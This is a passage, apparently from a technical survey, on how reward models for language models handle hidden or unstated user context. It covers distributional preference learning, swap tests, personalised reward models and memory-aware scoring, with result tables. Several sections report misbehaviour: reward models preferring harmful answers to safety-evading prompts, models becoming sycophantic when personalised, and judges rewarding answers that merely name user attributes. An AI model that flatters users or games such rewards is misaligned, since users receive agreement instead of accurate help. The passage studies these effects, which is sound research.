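Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved the Borda count theorem, also devised a way to find where hidden context affects a dataset. In distributional preference learning (DPL), the reward model outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each answer instead of a single score. Together they describe a bell curve of the utilities that the answer has for different people or by different standards. When someone chooses answer *a* over answer *b*, the loss is

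L = −log Φ[(μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)],

where Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below *t*. Suppose the two means are 1.0 and 0.4. If both standard deviations are 0.3, the model predicts that *a* wins 92% of the time. If both are 1.0, it predicts 66%.

Pooled comparisons can reveal the variance because a divisive answer has an unusual pattern of wins. In the artificial data that the researchers used to check the theorem, the options that were worthless to half the people won half their comparisons with the other options, weak or strong. A single score can't reproduce that pattern, but a wide bell curve comes closer, and DPL gave those options a high variance. A second version, categorical DPL, replaces the bell curve with probabilities for ten evenly spaced utility values.

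For a whole dataset, the researchers use a measure borrowed from regression:

r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + average of σ(a)²).

The numerator of r² is the variance of the means across answers. If that variance is 4 and the average variance within answers is 1, r² is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The remaining 0.2 is the model's estimate of the share of variation due to hidden context.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the measure on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, after the relabelling described earlier. They trained 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on each kind of label separately and on both together. The model trained on both could not see which standard each label followed, and its r² was lower.

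| Training data | r², mean and variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Merged | 0.53 | 0.41 |

An r² of 0.53 appears both for data judged by a single standard and for the merged data, so no fixed r² value shows that a dataset has hidden context. A developer can compare r² only between models of the same type.

The researchers also tested whether the merging did any harm. They collected 187 pairs of chatbot answers, one safe and one harmful in each pair, to prompts written to get around safety training. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer higher and how often it agreed with people about helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

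| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Merged | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Merged | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, low quantile | Merged | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Merged | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, low quantile | Merged | 13.4% | 66.2% |

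The harmlessness model avoided nearly all the harmful answers but judged helpfulness no better than chance. The merged model was a compromise between the two standards, and it preferred the harmful answer in a quarter of the pairs.

The low-quantile rows use the variance to rank answers cautiously, by the utility that each one has a 99% chance of exceeding. For a bell curve, this is about μ − 2.33σ. A harmful answer with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0 scores −1.33, so it ranks below a safe answer with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, which scores −0.20. In the categorical model, this rule cut the rate from 32.1% to 13.4% without lowering accuracy on helpfulness.

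The same caution would hurt the students who need information about the Pell Grant. Mentioning the grant is worth −1 to most students and +10 to the rest, so its low quantile is −1, and the answer that leaves it out scores higher, at 0. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend reading high-variance answers before deciding what to do about them.

### Why variance doesn't identify the context

If nurses and patients want different answers to the painkiller question, DPL can give both answers a high variance. It would give them the same variance if the disagreement were between old and young users, or between people in a hurry and people with time to read. So identifying the context requires records of who was choosing and why.

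The variance may come from careless choices rather than a lasting difference, since carelessness also flattens win rates and lowers r². Saravanan and colleagues prove that when a lasting difference and simple wavering produce the same pooled choices, any test that uses only those choices has at least a 50% chance of error in one of the two cases.

The loss also leaves the size of the variance undetermined. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number leaves all predicted choices unchanged. The ratio r² also stays the same, but standard deviations can't be compared between models.

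Fang and colleagues address this by collecting two coarse labels for individual answers, which record whether each answer exceeds a low and a high standard of quality. Suppose the standards sit at 0 and 1 on the utility scale, and half of all judgements place an answer above the high one. If 84% place it above the low one, the bell curve must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If only 69% do, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. In their experiments, however, they took these labels from other reward models and AI judges, whose scores may not vary the way people's opinions do.

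r² is also ambiguous. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) notes that Bradley-Terry training doesn't determine how high one prompt's scores should be relative to another's, because every comparison is between answers to the same prompt. The same is true of the DPL loss. Raising the means of all the answers to one prompt by the same amount changes no prediction, but it can change the variance of the means across the dataset and therefore r². Calculating that variance within each prompt would avoid this problem.

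### Ignored context: the swap test

Once the context is in the input, a developer can test whether the model uses it by changing nothing else. Take answers 1 and 2 to the same request, and contexts *c* and *d*. The score margin under each context is

m(c) = r(c,1) − r(c,2) and m(d) = r(d,1) − r(d,2),

and the swap difference is S = m(c) − m(d).

Any score can be written as a part that depends only on the answer, a part that depends only on the context, and a remainder *g* that depends on the combination. The answer-only part is the prompt-free reward. It contributes the same amount to both margins, so it cancels in S. The context-only part raises or lowers both answers equally and has already cancelled within each margin. What remains is

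S = [g(c,1) − g(c,2)] − [g(d,1) − g(d,2)],

which measures how far the context changed the comparison between the two answers.

For the painkiller question, answer 1 is plain and answer 2 is clinical. Context *c* has a patient, and context *d* has a nurse. People prefer answer 1 for the patient and answer 2 for the nurse. The table shows four possible results.

| Margin for the patient | Margin for the nurse | Swap difference | Correct choices |
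|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 | 1 of 2 |
| 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 of 2 |
| 1.4 | −0.6 | 2.0 | 2 of 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.5 | 1 of 2 |

The word "nurse" moved the scores in the right direction, but with margins of 1.4 and 0.9, the model still chose the plain answer in both contexts. It therefore gets one of the two choices right, as a model that ignored context would. The average margin is 1.15 in favor of the plain answer, and the context adds or subtracts only 0.25. To reverse the choice, the swap difference would have to exceed twice the average margin, or 2.3.

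The first, second and fourth models would fall in the same class if judged by accuracy alone, but they need different repairs. The first doesn't use the context in this comparison, the second uses it too weakly to overcome a general preference for plain answers, and the fourth has learned the wrong association. The second model is little better than the first for training a policy, because training would amplify its remaining margin of 0.9.

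Score scales differ between reward models, so a developer comparing two models should divide each swap difference by the typical size of that model's margins. A generative reward model that only names a winner has no margin, but the developer can run it many times, in both answer orders, and use the share of runs each answer wins.

### Irrelevant contexts and paraphrases

A swap difference of 0.5 is weak evidence of context-sensitivity if adding any sentence at all would have produced it. The first control compares two contexts that should make no difference, such as a user who lives at number 12 and one who lives at number 14. Repeating this over many pairs gives the range of swap differences that irrelevant details produce, and the effect of "nurse" should fall well outside that range.

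*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) provides data for a control of this kind. The paper used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B to score identical answers under prompts that differed only in a demographic detail. Answers that a language model wrote for prompts describing a white person scored 0.331 higher under those prompts than under matching prompts describing a black person. Answers written for the prompts describing a black person also scored higher under the prompts describing a white person, but only by 0.153.

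The paper notes that most of that shift affects both groups of answers, so it cancels when the model ranks answers to one prompt. But subtracting one figure from the other gives an average swap difference of 0.178. Where race is irrelevant to the request, this difference is an effect of irrelevant context on the comparison itself, although the average doesn't show how many rankings were reversed.

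The swap test can't detect problems in the part of the score that cancels, but that part still matters to developers who use a reward model to filter training data across many prompts. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed each prompt's estimated average from the scores, the rankings within each prompt stayed the same. But the selected answers became less helpful by 0.07 to 0.33 points, on a scale from 0 to 4, for all six reward models in their main analysis.

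The second control rewords the context without changing its meaning, as Zhou and Li did with whole prompts. A developer might compare "I'm a nurse", "I work in nursing" and "I'm on the nursing staff here". If the swap differences are 2.4, 0.3 and −0.2, the model is responding to a phrase rather than the user's profession. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also rescored answers under three paraphrases, a generic instruction, and prompts belonging to other answers.

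### Prompt-free reward

The swap test needs someone to write contexts, but Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, use an ordinary dataset to estimate the part of the reward that doesn't depend on the prompt. They first took answer pairs from the training data of the reward model QRM-Llama3-8B and replaced each prompt with others from the same dataset. The score gaps between answers stayed centred on their original values, so the answers alone largely determined them. Some of this is reasonable, since a clear, correct answer may beat a garbled one under almost any prompt. But it leaves little room for the prompt to change which answer scores higher.

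They then split each gap between two answers into a prompt-free and a prompt-related part. Mao and colleagues describe the first as the preference that the model would have if the prompt were unknown. Formally, it is the number *t* for which

average over prompts x of 1 / (1 + e^−(Δr(x) − t)) = 1/2,

where Δr(x) is the score gap under prompt *x*. Subtracting *t* makes the two answers equally likely to win on average. With two equally likely prompts and gaps of 1.4 and 0.9, *t* is 1.15, the same lean that the swap test found, and the prompt-related parts are +0.25 and −0.25.

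The formula averages predicted choices, so one extreme prompt can't dominate. If the gaps under three equally likely prompts were 5, 0 and 0, *t* would be about 1.05, while the plain average of the gaps would be 1.67. Since the left-hand side falls steadily as *t* rises, a computer can find *t* by repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

Choosing the prompts is the harder step, because most prompts in a dataset have nothing to do with a given pair of answers. Mao and colleagues weight each prompt by the probability that it would have produced both answers. When they can't calculate that probability, they give the original prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among randomly chosen prompts, so the estimate depends on the fixed weight they pick.

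The method also selects training pairs by estimating how much the prompt-free part of the reward favours the chosen answer. It trains on pairs where this advantage is small and returns the others to the pool for later. A pair with a large prompt-free advantage can reach a low loss without the model using the prompt, so more training on it could strengthen the bias.

Reweighting raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, from 0.72 to 0.82 for a model built on Llama 3 and from 0.66 to 0.75 for one built on Mistral. RRM, a method that adds artificial comparisons to the training data, reached 0.77 and 0.70, respectively. When the reward model picked the best of 32 drafts, the win rate on a chatbot test that corrects for length was 44.7% with reweighting, compared with 35.8% with ordinary training.

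RewardBench doesn't present the same two answers under contexts that reverse the choice, so these gains don't show that the model would now serve a nurse better. One of the smaller experiments came closer to testing this. The researchers copied existing comparisons, reversed the preference in each copy, and added a sentence to its prompt asking for the longest or shortest possible answer. Ordinary training on the enlarged dataset lowered accuracy on RewardBench from 52.0% to 46.4%, because the model learned to prefer the originally rejected answers. Reweighting raised it back to 51.6%.

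But the reweighting did so by giving priority to the original comparisons, and the experiment did not test whether the model followed the new sentence about length. Mao and colleagues also assume that the reward is the sum of its two parts. They do not apply the method to generative reward models, whose verdicts can depend on answer order, or to DPO's implicit rewards, which become unstable when the prompt and answer don't belong together.

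### Attention, causal and counterfactual methods

In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed progressively more of each conversation, starting from the beginning, before a reward model scored the replies. Accuracy fell from 72.0% to 68.5% with 90% of the context removed, and to 61.8% with 97% removed. The small drop at 90% does not necessarily mean the model ignored context, because they also found that relevant information tends to come near the end. The 10% that remained may often have contained the user's question.

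The AttnRM training method uses a language model to mark the relevant passages, then trains the reward model to give those passages more attention, spread evenly over their words. Attention is the weight that a network places on each word while processing the text. A high weight on a word doesn't guarantee that the word affects the ranking, so a swap test would still be necessary. Average accuracy on four unfamiliar test sets rose from 58.8% to 60.7%, but the experiments used only one base model.

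Another approach measures how much an answer reveals about its prompt. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a decoder predicts a numerical summary of the prompt from the answer alone. The decoder's error is small when the answer is clearly about the prompt, and this error serves as an extra training signal. For a 9-billion-parameter model, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. In a separate test, the model scored an on-topic answer above one that drifted off topic 64.2% of the time, up from 50.0%.

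This can catch an answer to the wrong question, but the decoder could probably reconstruct the question from either painkiller answer, since both are on topic. The method can also work against safety training, because a refusal contains less information about a harmful request than a compliant answer does. Lu and colleagues switch the signal off in extreme cases, but accuracy on safety still fell from 89.7% to 88.2%.

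In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) keep the prompt fixed and use simple rules to remove formatting, padding or stock phrases from the chosen answer while trying to preserve its content. If the score margin then shifts a lot or changes sign, they give the pair less weight in training. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, a test with misleading differences in style, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a model with 4 billion parameters. Accuracy fell to 38.5% when they measured the shifts only once, before training, instead of repeatedly during it.

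DynaCF detects reliance on surface features, which can be one reason a model neglects context. It doesn't test the effect of changing the context, and it treats style as irrelevant by design. Brevity may be part of what makes an answer better for a nurse in the middle of a shift, so a method that discounts every preference for brevity could remove one the model should keep.

### An audit procedure

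An audit for both failures starts with real requests that more than one kind of user could have written. For each request, the developer selects two answers and writes two contexts that might reverse which answer people prefer. People from the relevant groups then choose between the same two answers, so a nurse judges them for the nurse context and a patient for the patient context. They should be able to say they have no preference, and some should judge the same pairs again after a week or more.

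The repeated judgements show whether there is a lasting difference, but estimating this separately for each question is rarely practical. To guarantee a correct diagnosis of 100 questions that are not close calls, with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 30,000 repeated judgements per question and even more single ones, by Saravanan and colleagues' formulas. These are cautious upper limits, and their simulations needed far fewer, but most developers will still have to estimate lasting disagreement for whole groups of questions.

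Next, the developer selects the pairs on which people's preferences really do reverse between contexts. A majority of three people in each context is too weak a standard, because if everyone chose at random, a quarter of the pairs would still appear to reverse in the predicted direction. Requiring at least eight of ten people in each context reduces that to about 0.3%. The sample sizes below use a 95% confidence level, with an 80% chance of detecting the group difference in the second row.

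| Purpose | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate the model's success rate to within 5 points | About 400 reversal pairs |
| Detect a difference between success rates of 70% and 80% in two groups | About 300 reversal pairs per group |
| Estimate to within about 6 points how much more often two people disagree than one person asked twice | About 400 pairs, each judged by two people and repeated by one |

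The first row implies 8,000 human judgements, not counting those for pairs that fail to qualify. Pairs built from the same request are not independent, so the margin of error should come from resampling whole requests, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski do with prompts.

The main result is the share of reversal pairs on which the model chooses correctly in both contexts. A model that ignores context scores zero, and random choice scores 25%. The human baseline should come from people who did not help select the pairs, since the selection favours pairs on which the first judges happened to agree. If a new judge matches the majority 85% of the time in each context, and the two judgments are independent, the baseline is 72%. A model at 65% would then be close to human performance.

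The audit also needs pairs whose ranking should not reverse. Nurses and patients should both prefer a correct dose to a wrong one, and a model that switches to the more technical answer whenever the context contains "nurse" would fail this test. The developer can run the irrelevant contexts and paraphrases on the same pairs.

Evaluations should report results separately for goals, expertise and culture, and for each user group and language with enough pairs. They should also separate the two contexts of each pair, because a model that favours the same kind of response in every context may be right for nearly every patient and wrong for nearly every nurse. An average of 50% would conceal this difference. Time horizon needs a separate study with delayed judgements.

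Passing the audit shows that a model can use the contexts stated in it. The model may still fail when a nurse doesn't mention her job, or when the audit didn't test the relevant fact. A pass also doesn't show that the original labellers agreed, since a model can learn what nurses need from general text while its default ranking still reflects the labellers' disagreement. The audit scores fixed answers, so the developer would have to test the trained policy separately to find out whether nurses receive the answers they need.

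## Giving the reward model the missing context

A developer can train a reward model to use stated context better, or find out the context when the prompt omits it. The inequality from Pitis and colleagues shows how much each approach can help, because it has one term for the error in judging with the right context and another for the error from assuming the wrong context.

### Judging errors and inference errors

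Suppose a nurse asks the painkiller question, and the clinical answer is worth 2.0 more to her than the plain one. If her prompt said "nurse", the reward model would score the clinical answer 1.2 higher, so its judging error is 0.8. But the prompt doesn't mention her profession, so the model scores the answers as if for a patient and rates the plain one 1.8 higher. The inference error is the difference between these two estimates, 3.0, which makes the total error 3.8. Giving the model her profession would remove 3.0 of this, while better training on nurses' preferences could remove at most 0.8.

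Another reward model might score the plain answer 1.8 higher for patients and 1.5 higher for nurses. Its total error would also be 3.8, but 3.5 of that would be judging error, so asking the user about her profession would hardly help.

Many prompts fit more than one kind of user. For these, Pitis and colleagues derive a more general bound:

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z) |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z| |p(z) − p̂(z)|.

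Here Δ is the true average difference in value between the two answers, Δ_z is the difference in context *z*, and a hat marks the reward model's estimate. p(z) is the share of people who send the prompt in context *z*, and p̂(z) is the share implicit in the model's estimate. An error in the share matters most in contexts where the model estimates a large difference between the answers.

Getting each group's share right doesn't help a minority, however. In the earlier mix of 70% patients and 30% nurses, if each group values its preferred answer 2.0 more than the other, the average difference is 0.7 × 2.0 − 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.8 in favour of the plain answer. A reward model with no error of either kind would still rank the plain answer first for a nurse who doesn't mention her job.

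A more detailed context makes it easier to judge which answer is preferred, but the context itself is harder to infer. At one extreme, the context could be "the preferred answer is B", which leaves nothing to judge but is as hard to infer as the preferred answer itself. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that the trade-off is smooth between the extremes. This fits their tests, in which accuracy dropped from criteria to scenarios to user profiles.

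### Retraining on reversed preferences

To reduce judging errors, Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral RM, one of the scalar reward models in their preference-reversal tests, on about 34,000 comparisons. The comparisons came from the training portions of their two reversal datasets and from UltraFeedback, an ordinary comparison dataset. A model can't reach a low loss on the reversal data without using the context.

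| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stated criteria | 86.7% | 98.5% |
| Scenarios | 74.9% | 96.2% |
| User profiles | 70.7% | 80.3% |
| System prompts | 67.9% | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena, with a guessed context | 79.3% | 78.1% |

These results are from 2024, and all the tests except the last use synthetic data. The training and test prompts for the criteria and scenarios didn't overlap, but GPT-4 Turbo produced both sets by the same procedure. The retrained model scored 98.5%, slightly above the 97% that people reached on a sample, so it may have learned some patterns from that procedure as well as how to use context. The system-prompt test is a better check because other researchers had written the prompts and answers. Accuracy on that test still rose by 11 points.

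The Chatbot Arena choices came from real people, but nobody had recorded the context. GPT-4 inferred one from the prompt and the two answers, and the retrained model did no better than the original with these inferred contexts. When GPT-4's input included the person's choice, retraining raised accuracy from 85.9% to 90.9%. Those contexts may reveal the choice, but the contrast still suggests that retraining helps only when someone can supply a good description of what the user wanted.

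### Inferring a profile from past choices

A user's earlier choices can supply that description. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write a profile of each of the five invented users in their profile test, based on a few of that user's choices. They then gave each profile to the retrained reward model.

| Information about the user | Average of five users | Most unusual user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8% | 31.3% |
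| Profile from 2 choices | 63.7% | 55.5% |
| Profile from 8 choices | 69.6% | 66.9% |
| Profile from 32 choices | 76.2% | 76.4% |
| True profile | 80.3% | 81.5% |

With 32 choices, the inferred profile was only four points worse than the true one. The remaining 20% of errors occurred even with the true profile, so they came from judging or from inconsistent labels. Individual users' gains differed widely from the average. Two users whose tastes ran against the model's defaults gained 45 and 39 points from 32 choices, while the other three gained between 8 and 14.

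Real people would probably need to supply more choices than GPT-4 Turbo, which based its choices on a fixed description. When people judged answers to their own ChatGPT queries a second time, they made the same choice only 68% of the time.

### Four designs for personalised reward models

A personalised reward model takes information about the user as a further input. Researchers have tried several ways of representing that information.

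Variational preference learning (VPL), a method from 2024, describes each user by a short list of numbers called a latent variable. An encoder network takes some of the user's past comparisons and produces a probability distribution over such lists. The reward model then scores an answer using the prompt, the answer and a list drawn from the distribution. Training adjusts both networks together, so the numbers come to represent whatever distinguishes one user's choices from another's without anyone having to name the differences. VPL needs comparisons grouped by user, which pooled data doesn't provide.

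A simpler design gives every user the same features and lets only the weights differ. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, define the score for user *h* as

r_h(x,y) = w_h1 φ_1(x,y) + w_h2 φ_2(x,y) + …,

where each φ is a feature of the answer and each w is how much the user cares about it. Suppose the plain painkiller answer scores 0.9 for simplicity and 0.2 for precision, and the clinical one scores 0.2 and 0.9. A patient with weights of 2.0 and 0.5 gives the answers 1.9 and 0.85, and a nurse with the weights reversed gives them 0.85 and 1.9.

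The reward model learns the features from comparisons, each labelled with the rater's anonymous number. For a new user, the developer freezes the features and fits only the weights, by ordinary logistic regression on 10 to 90 comparisons. Barreto and colleagues tested this mostly on simulated raters. When the raters largely agreed, adapting to a new user helped little. When they held opposing preferences, a model that didn't distinguish between them predicted no better than chance, while the adapted model still predicted new users' choices. In one best-of-40 test with 30 comparisons per user, the adapted model's answer was better for one of the users about 66% of the time, ignoring ties.

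Both designs require data on which choices came from the same person. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses pooled comparisons instead. It trains several small scoring heads on top of a frozen reward model, along with a router that weights the heads based on the prompt. The predicted chance that A wins is the weighted average of the heads' Bradley-Terry probabilities. This mixture can represent disagreement between people, with one head assigning a high probability to A and another to B. However, different sets of heads can fit the same pooled choices, so a head need not correspond to a real group of people.

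The second stage trains the router to weight the heads according to context. It uses about 50 comparisons for each attribute, such as clarity or humour, and each comparison comes with a stated context. After each comparison, the method multiplies each head's weight by a factor that grows with the probability the head gave to the correct choice. For example, at the simplest setting, two heads that start with equal weights and give the correct choice probabilities of 80% and 30% end up with weights of 73% and 27%. The router then learns to predict such weights from the prompt and its context.

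On the reversal data from Pitis and colleagues, MiCRo reached 82.2% accuracy, compared with 65.9% for a single-score model and 78.4% for a mixture with fixed weights. On HelpSteer2, it beat the single-score model by only two points. Its gain over that model on the reversal data shrank when both were trained on a much bigger general dataset, with MiCRo at 81.1% and the single-score model at 80.0%.

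*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a generative reward model that reads a few of the user's past choices and any stated preferences, then writes a short persona for the current situation. It derives weighted criteria from this persona and scores each answer against them. A nurse's criteria might give most weight to exact doses when she asks about a patient, and to a friendly tone when she asks for holiday ideas.

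Training begins with worked examples written by a stronger model. Reinforcement learning then gives the model 1 point for ranking the two answers correctly and up to 0.5 for criteria that cover the user's actual preferences. A final stage adds harder comparisons. When scoring, the system can also write several sets of criteria, including some based on similar users' histories, and average the results. The best setting used 16 sets for the user and 8 for similar users, so one score required 24 written judgements.

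### Results on common benchmarks

The table compares personalised reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B. Zhang, Lin and colleagues produced the figures for Chatbot Arena and PRISM, using comparisons selected as suitable for personalisation. Ma and colleagues produced the figures for Personalized RewardBench, which show the range over its three subjects. GPO predicts choices from examples of earlier choices, PAL describes each user as a blend of typical users, and SynthesizeMe adds a written persona to the prompt.

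| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM | Personalized RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, no personalisation | 67.2% | 63.3% | 58–61% |
| GPO | 57.9% | 57.3% | 59–68% |
| VPL | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58–67% |
| PAL | 57.3% | 56.7% | 49–51% |
| SynthesizeMe | 69.8% | 62.8% | 58–62% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% | – |
| P-GenRM, 24 judgements | 75.9% | 68.1% | – |

On Chatbot Arena and PRISM, three of the personalised methods did worse than an ordinary reward model that learned the population's average taste, though its larger, unfiltered training set may explain part of its lead. In *EpiPersona*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared VPL with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on the same two sources, and VPL scored about one point higher on each. Their own method, which separates lasting traits from the demands of the current situation, reached only 57.5% and 58.5% with the same base model.

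P-GenRM leads SynthesizeMe by about three points on Chatbot Arena, roughly the size of the combined standard error. Its lead on PRISM is more reliable.

The low scores on Personalized RewardBench are weaker evidence against personalisation than they seem. The benchmark has only one question per user, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt methods designed for several questions per user. The main test also withheld the user's profile, even from the personalised models, so it measured how well their training carried over to new questions. InternLM2-7B, a general reward model, scored 66% to 75%, higher than the personalised models.

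### Turning a profile into rubrics

In Ma and colleagues' profile experiment, adding the user's raw profile made the reward model less accurate, but rewriting the profile as a list of likely requirements, or rubric, reversed the loss. A separate language model, the planner, writes the rubric. It was trained on about 24,000 questions, along with the users' profiles and the points those users wanted covered. For a new question, the reward model scores the answers with the planner's rubric in its input.

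In terms of the bound, the planner infers the requirements and the reward model only has to judge. Gemini-3-Flash made almost no errors when it had the true requirements, so nearly all the remaining error came from inferring them. It is unclear how much the planner learned from each user's history, because it may also have learned what people generally want from such questions, and Ma and colleagues did not compare it with a planner that saw only the question.

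A written rubric has a practical advantage over a latent variable because the user can read and correct it. For example, a nurse who finds "prefers simple explanations" in her rubric can delete that line.

### Stating preferences in the prompt

Developers might not need a personalised reward model if the policy can follow a description of the user. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated the value of each approach in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*. They fitted a statistical model to about 115,000 votes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). In their model, the value of an answer depends on its accuracy, its style, the language model that wrote it and the user's tastes. They then simulated users and predicted how often each strategy would beat a baseline of always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model among ten.

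| Strategy | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| Choose among ten models' answers, using the prompt | 54% |
| Give each user one fixed model | 55% |
| Choose among ten models' answers, using the prompt and the user's tastes | 65% |
| State the user's tastes in Gemini's prompt | 68% |
| Choose among original and steered answers, using the user's tastes | 77% |

Most of the gain came from information about the user. The 65% strategy is a form of best-of-N selection with a personalised reward model, since it scores ten finished answers by one user's tastes. Giving a single model a sentence or two of instructions did about as well with much less computation. Combining the two methods worked best, so they partly complement each other.

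The instructions work only if someone knows the user's tastes. Learning those tastes from 40 simulated choices closed 58% of the gap between the router given only the prompt and the one also given the user's tastes. Choosing a model before it had written anything was much less effective, with win rates of 50% to 54%, because one model's answers to the same prompt vary so much.

All these percentages are predictions, and no real user received a personalised answer. Links account for 42% of the gain from steering over a fresh answer without instructions, so the 68% depends heavily on how much people value links. The tastes are also mainly about accuracy, length, tone and formatting. A nurse needs different facts, and the study doesn't show how well either strategy would supply them.

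If stating preferences works this well, the reward model's main task is to preserve the policy's ability to follow them. For this, it needs no information about individuals beyond what the prompt states, but it must give that context proper weight. Retraining the reward model on reversed preferences helps it do so. Training with a reward model that ignores stated context can cause the policy to lose this ability.

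A user profile also helps most early in a conversation, before the user has revealed much, because *UXBench Pro* (2026) finds that profiles and conversation history contain partly the same information. At that stage, though, the system may know too little about a new user. In *TasteRoute*, a 2026 study of choosing between video generators, a router trained on pooled preferences did better than a personalised one until the user had provided about ten labelled groups of videos.

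### Remembered preferences that don't fit

More information about a user doesn't always lead to an answer the user prefers. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared answers to their own ChatGPT queries. The same language model wrote both answers in each pair, one with access to the person's stored memories and one without. The researchers chose pairs in which the memories made a substantial difference.

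| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Existing reward models did not reproduce this pattern. On comparisons with a clear preference, people chose the answer with memories 45% of the time. A Skywork reward model that also received the memories chose it 81% of the time, and GPT-5.2 as a judge chose it 67% of the time. Without the memories in its input, the Skywork model favored the other answer. Including the memories strongly affected its rankings, but its accuracy with them was only 52.9%, slightly below the 55% it would have reached by always choosing the answer without memories.

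The researchers then trained a small model on 12 features of each pair, and it correctly predicted 72.8% of choices by people who were not in its training data. Extra headings and greater length were its strongest signals. Memory features alone gave 62.5% accuracy and the other features alone gave 67.0%, so the memories added useful information, though the predictions relied largely on presentation. The researchers note that 72.8% is close to the 74% rate at which people repeated their own clear preferences. But if errors were equally likely on every pair, someone who knew each person's stable preference would predict about 85% of single choices, so there is probably room for improvement.

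Policies often fail to set a remembered preference aside when it does not apply. Lu and colleagues tested eight recent models on PairPref, the benchmark in which a preference applies in one situation but not in another. When the models wrote their own replies, they used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the scored pairs. These rates hardly changed when the researchers counted only pairs on which the model had chosen the right reply from a list.

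In the coffee example, Claude Opus 5 correctly chose the urn from the list when credit was short, but in its own reply it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. Lu and colleagues also tried an instruction explaining that a preference may be true but not apply, which cut Claude Opus 5's misuse in the selection task from 11.5% to 3.6% but had less effect on written replies. Another language model graded those replies, and the scoring excluded any that offered one option for each situation, although a user might find them helpful.

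These results suggest that training a reward model on reversed preferences should include cases where the right answer ignores the profile. If the more personalised answer is always preferred when a personal detail is present in the training data, the model can learn to reward any use of that detail.

### Flattery, stereotyping and privacy

A reward model fitted to a user's past choices will also learn the choices that serve the user badly. Someone who usually picks the answer that agrees with them would get a model that rewards agreement, and more choices of this kind would not correct it. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* gave 13 language models user profiles and retrieved memories. Their performance fell by an average of 61.7% on a test of sycophancy, 45.9% on a test of irrelevant personalisation, and 41.7% on a test of whether answers became too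 narrowly tied to known preferences. The study tested language models' answers, so the effect on reward models is an inference.

AI judges can also favour an answer that mentions the user's attributes, even if it suits the user no better. Language Interaction Lab (2026) reports that several open-weight models gave higher ratings to answers that named these attributes, while doing so barely affected people's ratings. Models that often named such attributes in their own answers also tended to reward this as judges. Claude was the exception and penalised it more than people did. A policy trained with a judge that rewards these mentions could learn to add "as a nurse, you'll know" to a dosage explanation written for patients, instead of adapting the explanation for a nurse.

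One safeguard is to limit what personalisation can affect. Barreto and colleagues suggest restricting the features or the weights, so that a user could, for example, change the weight on brevity but not make the weight on honesty negative.

Group membership is a weak substitute for information about the person. In a small test by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, giving an AI judge PRISM participants' age, religion, education and other demographic details raised its accuracy in predicting their choices from 62.4% to 63.3%. The participants' own instructions about style raised it to 64.2%. Relying on similar users can also reduce accuracy. When P-GenRM scored answers using only similar users' preferences, its accuracy on PRISM fell from 65.3% to 57.7%.

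Even a person's own history can mislead when the new situation is different. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues found that two methods based on written personas were 14 and 18 points less accurate when the current conversation was unlike the user's earlier ones, while their own method lost only 4 points. If a nurse has only asked about recipes, her history may show that she likes short answers, but not how much medical detail she needs.

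The designs carry clear privacy risks, though none of these studies measured them in use. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues warn that a learned persona may encode health conditions or political beliefs that the user never stated, and that a company could use the persona for surveillance or targeted persuasion. The reward-feature design makes it possible to keep each user's weights on their own device, which would reduce these risks. For the painkiller question, the assistant could get the missing context without a stored history by asking whether the user is a health professional.

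## Changing how conflicting preferences are combined

When one answer has to serve many people, knowing each person's context doesn't settle their disagreements. A town council that uses a language model to summarise a report for its website, for example, publishes the same summary for every resident. A chatbot is in a similar position when a user gives no clue about what they need. In both cases, someone has to decide how to combine conflicting preferences. Developers who pool comparisons have in effect chosen Borda count, often without discussing the choice.

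### Four rules applied to one example

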